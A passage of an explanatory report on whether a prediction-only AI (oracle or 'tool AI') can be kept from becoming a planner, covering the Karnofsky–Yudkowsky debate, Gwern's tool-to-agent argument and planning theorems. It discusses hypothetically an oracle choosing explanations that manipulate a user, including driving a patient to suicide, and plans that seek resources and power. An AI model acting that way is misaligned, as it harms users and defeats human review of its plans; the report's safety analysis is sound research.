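# Consequence prediction and planning: whether an AI that only predicts can be kept from becoming a planner

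## World models, evaluation and search

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by predicting where different courses of action would lead. A chess program plans when it follows possible moves several turns ahead, and a navigation app plans when it compares routes. A system can also predict without choosing an action. A weather model, for example, forecasts rain, but the person who reads the forecast decides whether to take an umbrella.

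The difference interests AI safety researchers because a system that predicts and reports looks easier to control than one that acts. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles, which are AIs built only to answer questions, and finds considerable challenges even with this design. One difficulty is that a planner contains a predictor, and the code that turns the predictor into a planner can be very short. Whether an AI that only predicts can be kept that way depends on what a programmer would have to add to make it plan.

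### The parts of a planner

A planner needs a world model, a source of candidates, a goal score and a selection rule. A world model is anything that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. It may be a hand-written program, a neural network or part of one. The source of candidates supplies possible actions or plans (sequences of actions). The goal score is a number that measures how well a predicted outcome meets the goal. The selection rule keeps one candidate, usually the one with the highest score. A planner need not carry out the plan it chooses. A navigation app, for example, plans a route that the driver follows.

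The standard way to write a world model is as a conditional probability:

P(s′ | s, a)

This is the probability that the next situation is s′, given that the present situation is s and the system takes action a. If the world is fully predictable, one s′ has probability 1 and all others have 0. The a to the right of the bar matters most in what follows. It makes the prediction action-conditioned, meaning that it is about what happens if the system takes a stated action rather than what usually happens next.

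### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot in an office mail room has a parcel for a desk two squares east and two north. At each of four steps, it can move one square east, move one square north, or wait. Coordinates give the number of squares east and north of the mail room, so the mail room is (0,0) and the desk is (2,2). The floor at (1,1) is wet, and (0,2) is the kitchen, where a robot gets in people's way. The goal score gives 10 points if the robot is at the desk after the fourth step. It subtracts 3 points for each step that ends on the wet floor and 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen.

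Someone proposes the plan east, north, east, north. Consequence modeling means using the world model to predict the outcomes of a possible action. Here it takes four one-step predictions, which place the robot at (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) and then (2,2). The robot reaches its destination after crossing the wet floor once, so the plan scores 7. Predicting the outcome of one given plan and rating it against a goal is called evaluation. It doesn't show whether another plan would score higher.

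Search generates many candidate plans, evaluates them and keeps the best. With 3 actions at each of 4 steps, there are 81 plans. The first step takes 3 predictions, the second takes 9 (3 for each of the 3 resulting situations), the third 27 and the fourth 81, for a total of 120. Running each plan separately from the beginning would take 324, but plans that start alike can share their first predictions. Only six plans reach the desk, those with two moves east and two north in some order. Four of them cross the wet floor and score 7. North, north, east, east goes through the kitchen and scores 9. East, east, north, north avoids both the wet floor and the kitchen and scores 10, so the search returns it, although nobody had proposed it.

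The code for the two procedures looks like this:

```
def evaluate(state, plan):
    score = 0
    for action in plan:
        state = predict(state, action)
        score = score - penalty(state)
    return score + arrival_points(state)

def best_plan(state, steps_left):
    if steps_left == 0:
        return arrival_points(state), []
    options = []
    for action in ("east", "north", "wait"):
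        next_state = predict(state, action)
        score, rest = best_plan(next_state, steps_left - 1)
        options.append((score - penalty(next_state), [action] + rest))
    return max(options, key=lambda option: option[0])
```

Both call the same function, `predict`, which is the world model. The list of three actions is the source of candidates, `penalty` and `arrival_points` make up the goal score, and `max` is the selection rule. In symbols, if G is the goal score, evaluation computes

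V(a₁, …, a₄) = the expected value of G(s₁, …, s₄), with each sₜ drawn from P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and search computes the plan for which V is largest. The search adds a maximum over plans and leaves P as it was.

It also takes more computation. Over ten steps, evaluating one plan takes 10 predictions and checking every plan takes 88,572, and the number grows even faster when outcomes are uncertain. Practical planners therefore try only some of the candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) makes this point about Google Maps, which does not check every route. The essay answers Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had sketched a safe, map-like AI as a loop much like the one above. His loop predicts the outcome of each action, scores it, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that the loop is short because all the hard work is hidden in the functions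 it calls, from understanding what the user wants to explaining the answer. This objection is fair, and it applies to the robot too. Writing a good `predict` for a real office could take years, but anyone who already has one can write `best_plan` in a few minutes.

Real robots usually replan as they act, a method engineers call model predictive control. As Zhu (2026) describes it in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the system predicts the outcomes of candidate action sequences over some number of steps and picks the one expected to end nearest the goal. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Observing the result at each step keeps prediction errors from accumulating.

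### Oracle, planner and agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. The table compares the parts of an agent with those of the other kinds of system.

| System | World model | Source of candidates | Goal score | Selection rule | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Evaluator | yes | no, the user brings the plan | yes | no | no |
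| Planner | yes | yes | yes | yes | optional |
| Agent | often | often | often | yes, or a learned habit of choosing | yes |
| Oracle | usually | possibly | possibly | possibly | none beyond answering |

The oracle's row has so many gaps because the definition of an oracle concerns only the last column. An oracle asked "How should the parcel get to the desk?" may well run a full search before it answers, and Yudkowsky called such a system a planning oracle. The agent's row is loose because some agents never predict consequences. They act from a policy, a learned rule that maps situations directly to actions.

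In current systems the model at the centre is often a large language model, a neural network that starts out as a predictor of text. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it, which calls the model repeatedly and uses its answers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats the model alone as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. In the survey, the scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and the system's behaviour depends on both model and scaffold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for Australia's AI Safety Institute, uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and "scaffold" only for added tools and memory, while the wider sense of "scaffold" covers both.

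Reid and colleagues say that the loop turns a language model into an agent but does not make it a competent one. Today's agents owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model by rewarding success at multi-step plans and tool use. The model inside a modern agent has therefore often been trained to act as one, so its success is weak evidence of how well a model trained only to predict would perform in a loop.

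The reverse inference is also weak. A bare model may give reassuring answers about what it would do, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that the same model will behave accordingly inside a scaffold. Its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing would all have to be alike in the relevant ways in both settings, and the inputs are far larger and more complex when the model runs in a loop.

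### A contested term

Recent papers may not use "world model" in the sense given above. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds software for generating 3D environments, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". People apply it to a video generator whose flames are physically impossible, a language model that improvises a game and a physics engine that simulates combustion. The essay sorts these systems by output. A renderer produces images, a simulator produces the state of the world (its geometry and physics), and a planner produces actions. The essay therefore counts a planner as one kind of world model, whereas in the sense used above a world model is one of a planner's four parts.

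Reinforcement learning uses the term more narrowly. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it often means a learned version of P(s′ | s, a) together with a predictor of reward, the number that training aims to raise. A reward predictor is a goal score, so a "world model" of this type already has two of a planner's four parts. This is important if someone offers it as a system that only predicts. Zhu counts any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, which includes models that don't take actions as input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus and proposes a definition limited to the physical world, which would exclude a simulator of websites.

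*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, provides a more useful scheme for this report by grading models by what they can support. A plausible model keeps its predicted states consistent. A controllable model also responds correctly to interventions, and an actionable model does both and is useful for making decisions. A video model could show a convincing robot arm lifting a cup but be no help in deciding how to move the arm. How close a system is to being a planner, whatever it is called, depends on whether it accepts an action as input, whether its predictions respond correctly to that action, and whether it also outputs a score.

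### What "it only predicts" describes

Some predictors are hard to plan with because they have no input for an action. Suppose engineers train a model on logs from days when human operators steered the delivery robot around the wet floor. Given the square (1,0), the model predicts (2,0), because the operators nearly always went east from there. It cannot be used to predict what would follow a move north. Zhu observes that models of this type average over whatever behaviour is in their data, which limits their use for planning. GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather by repeatedly predicting the next state of the atmosphere, also has no input for an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* does not count it as an agentic world model because it selects no interventions. A search loop around such a forecaster could vary only the starting weather.

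Even so, the line between predicting and choosing runs partly through how people use a model. Zhu shows why with a piece of elementary probability. Let h be the history so far, g the task, a the next action and o′ the next observation. A model that has learned how actions and observations go together in its data has learned the joint distribution on the left, which splits in two ways:

P(a, o′ | h, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(o′ | h, a, g)

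P(a, o′ | h, g) = P(o′ | h, g) × P(a | h, o′, g)

All four factors on the right are predictions. P(o′ | h, a, g) is a world model, which predicts the outcome of an action. P(a | h, g) predicts the next action, and a system that carries out that prediction is following a policy. P(o′ | h, g) predicts the next outcome without being given the action. P(a | h, o′, g) predicts the action given the outcome, so someone who wants that outcome can use the prediction as advice.

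Developers already build single models that can both predict and plan. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, as the Shanghai team describes it, has one mode that generates video, another that predicts the results of stated actions, and a third that proposes actions for a robot along with the observations that should follow. All three modes share one architecture, and the model's role depends on its inputs and outputs and on some further training. According to World Labs, rendering, simulating and planning all depend on knowledge of geometry, physics and dynamics, which is a reason to expect more such models.

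So a system that only predicts can become a planner once someone writes a loop that uses its predictions to choose a plan. The robot's `predict` function was the same in `evaluate` and in `best_plan`, and inspecting it alone would not have revealed which of them was calling it.

### Two claims

Two claims about predictors come up in arguments over safe AI design. The first is that evaluation and planning use the same world model, so a system that can judge a given plan by its consequences already has the part of a planner that is hardest to build. The second is that a system that only predicts can be kept from being turned into a planner by ordinary code wrapped around it. These claims are in tension, because the more evaluation and planning share, the less must be added to a predictor to make it a planner. Both can be tested mathematically and on working systems that play games, move robots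 and use websites.

The claim that prediction and planning share a world model could be wrong, because rating a plan might not require one. A dispatcher who has seen a thousand deliveries can rate a route at a glance, without tracing it step by step, and a program can learn to do the same from experience. If plans could generally be rated this way, it would also weaken the case for keeping predictors harmless by controlling access to their predictions, since a system could choose good plans without predicting their consequences.

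A world model may also be good enough for evaluation but not for search. Suppose a glass partition stands between (2,0) and (2,1), and the robot's model leaves it out. The model is wrong about a single move, which comes up in 4 of the 120 predictions. It still correctly predicts 7 points for east, north, east, north. But the search chooses east, east, north, north, which leads into the glass. The model predicts 10 points for this route and the robot scores 0, when the route through the kitchen would have scored 9. Replanning after each step does not help, because the robot meets the partition at the third step, too late to reach the desk another way.

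The search picked that route because the mistake made it look best. A person who asks about one sensible plan may never encounter the error, but a search over all plans will find it if it raises a plan's score. Zhu similarly warns that methods which use a model to improve on past behaviour depend on the model's accuracy, particularly in situations unlike its training data. If errors like the missing partition are common, a loop around a predictor produces a bad planner. That would lend the second claim some support, but only while the predictor stays inaccurate, and most people who build predictors are trying to improve them.

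## Karnofsky's tool AI: a planner that only reports its plan

People repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small research group where Yudkowsky worked on giving powerful AI goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky doubted that this work was needed. He thought that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after different actions, its makers could have it report the results and leave the acting to people. He put this to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute, in a May 2011 phone call and six weeks of emails. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

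Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model. It suggests a route, which the user can follow, change or ignore. He later called this kind of system a tool AI, and he meant the idea to cover AI far more capable than any human.

Karnofsky's first sketch, sent on 13 May, had two lines. One computed a prediction from a fixed body of data and a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. Of a planner's four parts, this program has only the world model. Earlier the same day, Tallinn had pointed out that someone could connect such an oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that would repeatedly query the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn later asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." His doubt was about the actions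 rather than the loop, since a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

### The program line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a longer program, which Yudkowsky reprinted in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. With simpler names and a starting value added, it looks like this:

```
goal_score = build_goal_score(user_request)
leading_score = -infinity
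for action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal_score(outcome)
    if score > leading_score:
        leading_score = score
        leading_action = action
report(leading_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a goal score. Karnofsky said this required no more than a human-level understanding of what a speaker wants. The `for` line is the source of candidates, a fixed list of everything the user might do. The `predict` function is the world model. Karnofsky pictured it as the method people use to get from data to predictions, run on faster hardware with more data than anyone could read. He thought it was the only function that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The program then scores the predicted outcome, and the `if` block is the selection rule. The `report` function shows the winning action, broken into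 steps, on a map-like display, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky's program has all four parts of a planner. It does the same job as the delivery robot's `best_plan`, and it calls his two-line predictor as `predict`. He had more or less written Tallinn's master program himself, except that his ended by reporting the plan.

Replacing `report` with `execute` would make the planner an agent. It would act once per request, or keep acting if a second loop fed it fresh data. Karnofsky (2012) made the same comparison in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, describing a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximize some quantity given the data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers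 can separate these steps in most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one.

Karnofsky found this reassuring. Neither step instructs the tool to bring anything about, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. But if the two designs differ only in their last step, safety depends on who can edit that step. Karnofsky had also told Tallinn that even the two-line version would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

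### What Yudkowsky objected to

Yudkowsky replied that a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a predictive model of the world, and both have to find the user in that model to serve the user's wishes, so their builders face many of the same problems. This agrees with the claim that evaluation and planning share a world model, which Karnofsky's own pseudocode also supports.

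His remark that Google Maps does not check every route was aimed at the `for` line. He would begin a route planner with A*, a standard search method that first extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance left. If that was too slow, he would give the estimate more weight. The search then finishes sooner, but guarantees only a route within a known factor of the shortest. The plan therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal.

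Evaluating a solution can be much easier than searching for one, as the Rubik's Cube shows. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a cube and whether it ends up solved. Finding the shortest solution is much harder. With 18 possible turns at each step, there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 turns. There is also no perfect measure of how many turns separate two positions, so there is no reliable way to check whether a search is getting closer. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position.

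The delivery robot had only 81 plans to check, so a few lines of code were enough to turn its evaluator into a planner. With the cube, the same code would run practically forever. A perfect world model and a perfect goal score are therefore not enough to make a planner when good plans are rare and hard to recognize partway through. This helps keep a predictor from becoming a planner, but only to a limited extent, because the hard part of the cube is finding the *shortest* solution. Hobbyists solve it in a minute or two with memorized routines that take more turns, and most practical tasks need a good plan rather than the best one.

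Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle able to improve on humanity's solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code, as the cube's solvers did. This is plausible for an oracle that can plan in any field, but too strong as a rule about all planners, since chess programs beat grandmasters with search methods that people wrote.

The `report` line also worried him. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Similarly, if an oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. The program could give higher scores to plans that the user can understand, but it would then have to predict how the user will respond to each possible explanation and choose among explanations accordingly. Explaining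 would become one of its actions, and the user would be part of the world it acts on.

One of Yudkowsky's readers supplied an example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it, and predicts that on reading this the patient will commit suicide. The disease is then gone, at no cost, and the forecast of death was accurate. Scoring only how good the outcome is does not solve the problem, because the program might then choose a false explanation that leads the user to that outcome. (Even a forecaster that never plans can influence the person who asks, which a later section takes up.)

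### Karnofsky's rejoinder

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact version of his proposal, built on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it in full, but its equations are precise.

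Karnofsky's tool would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. Fixed routines with no goal score of their own would do the printing and answering, and the program would contain no procedure for carrying out the policy. People would study the output, adjust the goal score if the policy looked destructive, and carry out the policy by other means once it looked safe. He added that after enough successful rounds, "more automation may be called for."

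The fixed routines answer the example of the patient well, because no part of this program selects words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's remark about automation also shows that he did not expect people to stay in the loop forever. His tool AI was partly a way to test a planner before trusting it to act.

Yudkowsky doubted that fixed routines could describe a plan's effects adequately. AIXI predicts only its own inputs, using programs that could represent the world internally in any way, and its plans are just sequences of outputs. A routine that describes a plan's effects also needs information about which effects people care about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up large amounts of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A program without the information that people value music might leave this effect out, and one that listed every effect would never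 finish.

Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such difficulties. He could not understand a raw dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the display shows him what it predicts and why. Yudkowsky offered a harder case, the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, so the reasons for its recommendations would be considerably harder to trace. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for tracing them, but he had not checked. Today's large neural networks resemble the Netflix system more than the map, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But AI companies develop their systems by building and testing them, as Karnofsky expected, without first proving them safe.

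Other readers thought that Yudkowsky had answered the wrong proposal. To them, a tool is a decision aid for a small part of the world that its designers understand. A route planner treats the road system as a network and looks for a good path between two points. Its makers can inspect the network and test the program before anyone relies on it, and a mistake gets a driver lost. This is a good case for narrow tools, but Karnofsky was defending a general system, and he disagreed when Tallinn suggested that the proposed AI would have to be narrow. Part of a route planner's safety comes from people having designed its display as well as its model. A system that answered questions in any field would have to work out for itself how to present each answer.

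### An oracle that never ranks actions

Most of Yudkowsky's reply is about a program that searches. Karnofsky's two-line program does not search, so it is a better test of whether a pure predictor is safe.

If the AI only predicts, the problem of too many actions disappears, because the user proposes one action at a time and gets one prediction back. The problem of manipulative explanations shrinks, because a program that prints a probability in a fixed format cannot choose its wording, although someone must still decide which effects it should predict. The program still resembles an agent internally, but only in its world model.

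Yudkowsky had an older argument aimed at pure question-answerers. He wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think," in a passage that Karnofsky quoted and that is reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that the AI has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick its answer out of all possible responses. Karnofsky called this vague and noted that existing software optimizes powerfully without acting on the world. Yudkowsky was right that a good predictor may have to search, but it can search over calculations, scored by how much they improve the prediction, without needing a list of actions to take in the world.

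Tallinn had a related complaint, that the debate hid every potential problem inside `predict`. Karnofsky answered that a system comparing several actions must be able to estimate the results of each without performing it, as people do. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what the function predicts. A commenter on the reprint asked whether `predict` should assume that people carry out the action or that the program outputs it. In the office parcel example, it could predict what happens if the robot goes through the kitchen, or what happens if the screen suggests the kitchen. These can differ if people ignore the suggestion or react to it in other ways.

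Much of Yudkowsky's criticism of tool AI therefore doesn't apply to the two-line program, but Tallinn's master program remains a problem. Karnofsky went from a bare predictor to a program that loops over actions and ranks them in five days, presumably because a user wants to be told what to do. An oracle that comments only on the user's own ideas is much less useful. The remaining protection comes from the difficulty of search, as with the cube, and from the restraint of anyone who could write the loop.

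### The pressure to remove the person

Karnofsky was optimistic that people would refrain from letting a tool AI carry out its own plans. In 2011 he told Tallinn that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person," but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps, and that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds, all without anyone approving the action first.

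In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), Gwern argues that competition makes this the normal outcome. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, 90 for the program and 10 for the person who approves it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, it needs 0.9 seconds and the person still needs 10, so removing the person now makes the process about twelve times as fast. As the tool improves, its user therefore gains more by turning it into an agent.

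Besides being slower than the program, a person can make the team worse, as eventually happened in "advanced chess," where people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mostly prepare openings.

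Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so it may show this sooner than most work would. In 2012, a commenter on Yudkowsky's reply suggested a harder test, which was to check a decade later whether drones were carrying out missions on their own that required a pilot in 2012. Gwern reports that the US military long insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. This is a change in what officials would consider, which is weaker evidence than a count of missions would be.

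Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always do what a tool does by taking no action except to communicate, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It will often be better, because it can choose which data to collect, which examples to learn from and how long to think. These advantages are real, and Karnofsky's tool would give up some of them by using a fixed data set. But a program that picks its own training examples is acting only on its own training, and it could do this very well without having any goal in the wider world.

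Reports can have large effects even without an `execute` line. Gwern points out that Google Maps is meant to be followed, and that when enough drivers follow it, its routes change the traffic and can make congestion worse. People also check a tool's output less as they come to trust it. If a user accepts every recommendation without reading it, `report` has the same effect as `execute`.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he also concedes that a tool AI's design is not what keeps it a tool.

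### When the plan itself is dangerous

All of this assumes that a plan is safer if a person decides whether to carry it out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by the LessWrong writer Raemon based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, argues that this doesn't help much. Wentworth says that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to fit them by accident. This argument doesn't assume an agent, because the danger comes from searching for plans that work, whoever carries them out.

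An optimistic researcher would read the oracle's plans and reject the bad ones. The dialogue's objection is that the researcher might not be able to tell which are bad, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one. Training the oracle to produce plans that look reasonable could make this worse by favoring plans whose harm is hard to see.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debates with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialogue, replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster." The same argument is then plainly wrong, since chess programs search for winning moves without seizing anything. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis and granted that it might hold for taking over the galaxy. Tasks like founding a billion-dollar company fall between these extremes, and the argument gives no way to tell where the danger begins. Others in the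 discussion proposed that it begins with tasks that are both hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo asked why it should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

These tasks also differ in how easily people can check the answer. People can check whether a mathematical proof is valid without judging the intentions behind it. A plan to cure cancer has to work on patients, hospitals and governments, and they have no comparable way to check it.

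The dialogue's claim about most plans is also weaker than it sounds, because no planner draws at random from all the plans that would work. A planner's output depends on the source of its candidate plans, and a source that imitates human proposals will suggest mostly ordinary projects, at least until the search goes well beyond them. But a harmful plan is still harmful when a person carries it out, although the person may notice something the planner missed. Someone who carried the parcel along the robot's best-scoring route would see the glass partition and walk around it. With a plan for a new drug or a new company, the mistake may not be visible until long after the plan has begun.

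## Two theorems: from simulator to planner and from planner to simulator

When Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a loop that turns an oracle into a planner, Karnofsky said it probably would be. Ten years earlier, Kearns, Mansour and Ng had published much of the answer in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2001). They described a short program that turns any simulator into a near-optimal planner, and calculated how many times it has to call the simulator. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved a theorem in the opposite direction, showing that the choices of a sufficiently capable planner contain enough information to rebuild a simulator of its world.

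### Planning with nothing but a simulator

A simulator here is a world model that works by sampling. Given a situation s and an action a, it returns the reward for that step and one possible next situation s′, drawn with probability P(s′ | s, a). It does not have to list the other possible outcomes or their probabilities. Because it returns a reward, this simulator includes a goal score.

Suppose the delivery robot now works in a crowded office. A move may fail because somebody is in the way, and a situation includes where each person is standing and which doors are open. There are far too many situations to list, so the robot cannot use older planning methods that calculate a value for every one of them. Sparse sampling looks only at situations that might soon follow from the present one:

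1. From the present situation, call the simulator ten times for each of the three actions. This produces 30 possible next situations.
2. Do the same from each of the 30, which takes 900 more calls. Continue to the horizon, which is the number of steps the robot looks ahead.
3. Give every situation at the horizon a value of zero.
4. Work backwards. An action's value is the average, over its ten samples, of the reward plus the value of the situation that followed. A situation's value is the value of its best action.
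5. Carry out the best first action, observe the result and start again.

In code, steps 1 to 4 are two functions that call each other:

```
def value(situation, steps_left):
    if steps_left == 0:
        return 0
    return max(action_value(situation, action, steps_left)
               for action in ACTIONS)

def action_value(situation, action, steps_left):
    total = 0
    for i in range(SAMPLES):
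        next_situation, reward = simulate(situation, action)
        total = total + reward + value(next_situation, steps_left - 1)
    return total / SAMPLES
```

Everything the program knows about the office is in `simulate`. The rest would work unchanged for a chess program or a factory.

The number of samples does not have to grow with the number of possible situations, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The program needs only the average value of what follows a move east, and a small sample can estimate that average even though it gives a poor picture of everything that could follow. If no plan can earn more than V in total, the chance that an average of C samples is off by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/V²). This bound does not depend on the number of situations. Kearns and colleagues then show that the errors stay small as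 the program works backwards, because rewards, and the errors in estimating them, count for a fixed fraction less with each later step.

The horizon is what makes the method expensive. With k actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H steps, the program makes about (kC)^H calls. For the robot this is 30^H:

| Horizon | Calls to the simulator | Time at a million calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 900 | about a thousandth of a second |
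| 4 steps | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 8 steps | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 days |
| 12 steps | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 years |

These figures cover only the calls at the last step, and the earlier steps add 3 or 4 percent. They assume ten samples per action, far too few for the theorem's guarantee. Suppose a step earns at most 1 point and each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so no plan can earn more than 10 points. To guarantee a result within 1 point of the best, the paper's formulas require a horizon of 79 steps and about 56 billion samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁸⁷ calls. The theorem therefore proves that a general conversion from simulator to planner exists, but nobody could run it with that guarantee except on very small problems.

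Planning takes much less computation in some worlds. If every action has a single predictable outcome, one sample is enough, and a horizon of 8 steps takes about 3⁸ = 6,561 calls. Taking fewer samples at later steps, where rewards count for less, reduces the running time to about its square root, although it still grows exponentially. The planner can also merge identical situations. In the original parcel problem, a robot that goes east and then north reaches the same square as one that goes north and then east, so the planner needs to explore that square only once. For a horizon of ten steps, merging reduces the 88,572 predictions to 660. The exponential growth occurs in worlds where different actions keep leading to new situations, such as a crowded office.

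### Why a cleverer program does not help

Kearns and colleagues also proved that every planner that can only call the simulator has this problem. A world shaped like a tree shows why. Each step offers two actions that lead to different branches, and after H steps only one of the 2^H end points gives a reward. The simulator's output before the end doesn't indicate which branch leads to the reward, so the planner has to try the end points one by one. There are about a million of them at 20 steps and about a trillion at 40. A programmer could write a perfect simulator of this world in a few lines, but having a good world model does not make the search easy.

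Real problems usually offer more hints than a lock does. An engineer might describe each action by d numbers, called features, such as the distance left to the desk and the number of people nearby. Suppose the best total score the robot could still achieve after taking an action is always a weighted sum of that action's features, and only the weights are unknown. If the planner could look up these scores, it could work out the weights from about d of them and then choose an action by simple arithmetic.

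But the simulator returns the reward for only one step, and the planner has to work out the totals itself. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that in the worst case this still takes a number of calls exponential in d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. They constructed a world with a huge number of actions, where the planner doesn't know which one is best. The features of any two actions have almost nothing in common, so the planner learns very little about the others by trying one. At the last step the differences in reward are tiny, and random noise hides them. The planner must either try the actions one by one or repeat the last step an enormous number of times.

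Their construction needs exponentially many actions, which is unrealistic for a robot with three. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that the number of calls can be exponential with far fewer actions, once there are about d^(1/4) or √H of them, whichever is smaller. The paper also gives a planner for a small, fixed number of actions. If a weighted sum of features gives the best total obtainable from each situation, the number of calls this planner needs grows only polynomially with d and H, although the number of actions appears in the exponent. Good features can therefore make planning practical for a machine with few actions, but not in general.

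### What a good source of candidates saves

Guidance about which action to try can reduce search even more than information about scores. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduces *Levin tree search*, which gets this guidance from a policy that gives each action a probability. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The search examines paths in increasing order of length divided by probability, so short and likely paths come first.

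The search examines at most c situations before it reaches the goal, where c is the length of the path to the goal divided by that path's probability. Every path that the search examines earlier has a length of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c.

In the tree with 20 steps and a million end points, suppose a policy gives the correct action a probability of 90 percent at every step. The winning path then has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The path passes through 21 situations, counting the start, so the search examines at most 21/0.9²⁰, or about 173, situations before it finds the reward. If the policy gave the correct action a probability of only 10 percent at every step, the search would try the winning end point last. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*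 (2026) applies the method to language models, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves, for cases where queries to the model are limited.

An expert who answers only occasionally can also be enough. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL*, Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that can try actions freely and can also ask an expert what to do. They assume that a weighted sum of d features gives the expert's expected score from each situation. Their algorithm acts on the most optimistic weights that fit what it has seen so far. When it reaches a situation where no action fits those weights, it asks the expert, and the answer rules out a family of possible weights. The algorithm needs only about d questions, however long the horizon is, and the number of trial actions drops from exponential to polynomial. It is guaranteed to do about as well as the expert,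 but not necessarily better.

Given these results, the difficulty of search offers less protection. Developers train many predictors on records of what people did, and by Zhu's factorization such a model can also serve as a policy, often a good one. Someone who builds a planning loop around the model may be able to use it both to propose candidate actions and to simulate their consequences.

### Counting calls and counting time

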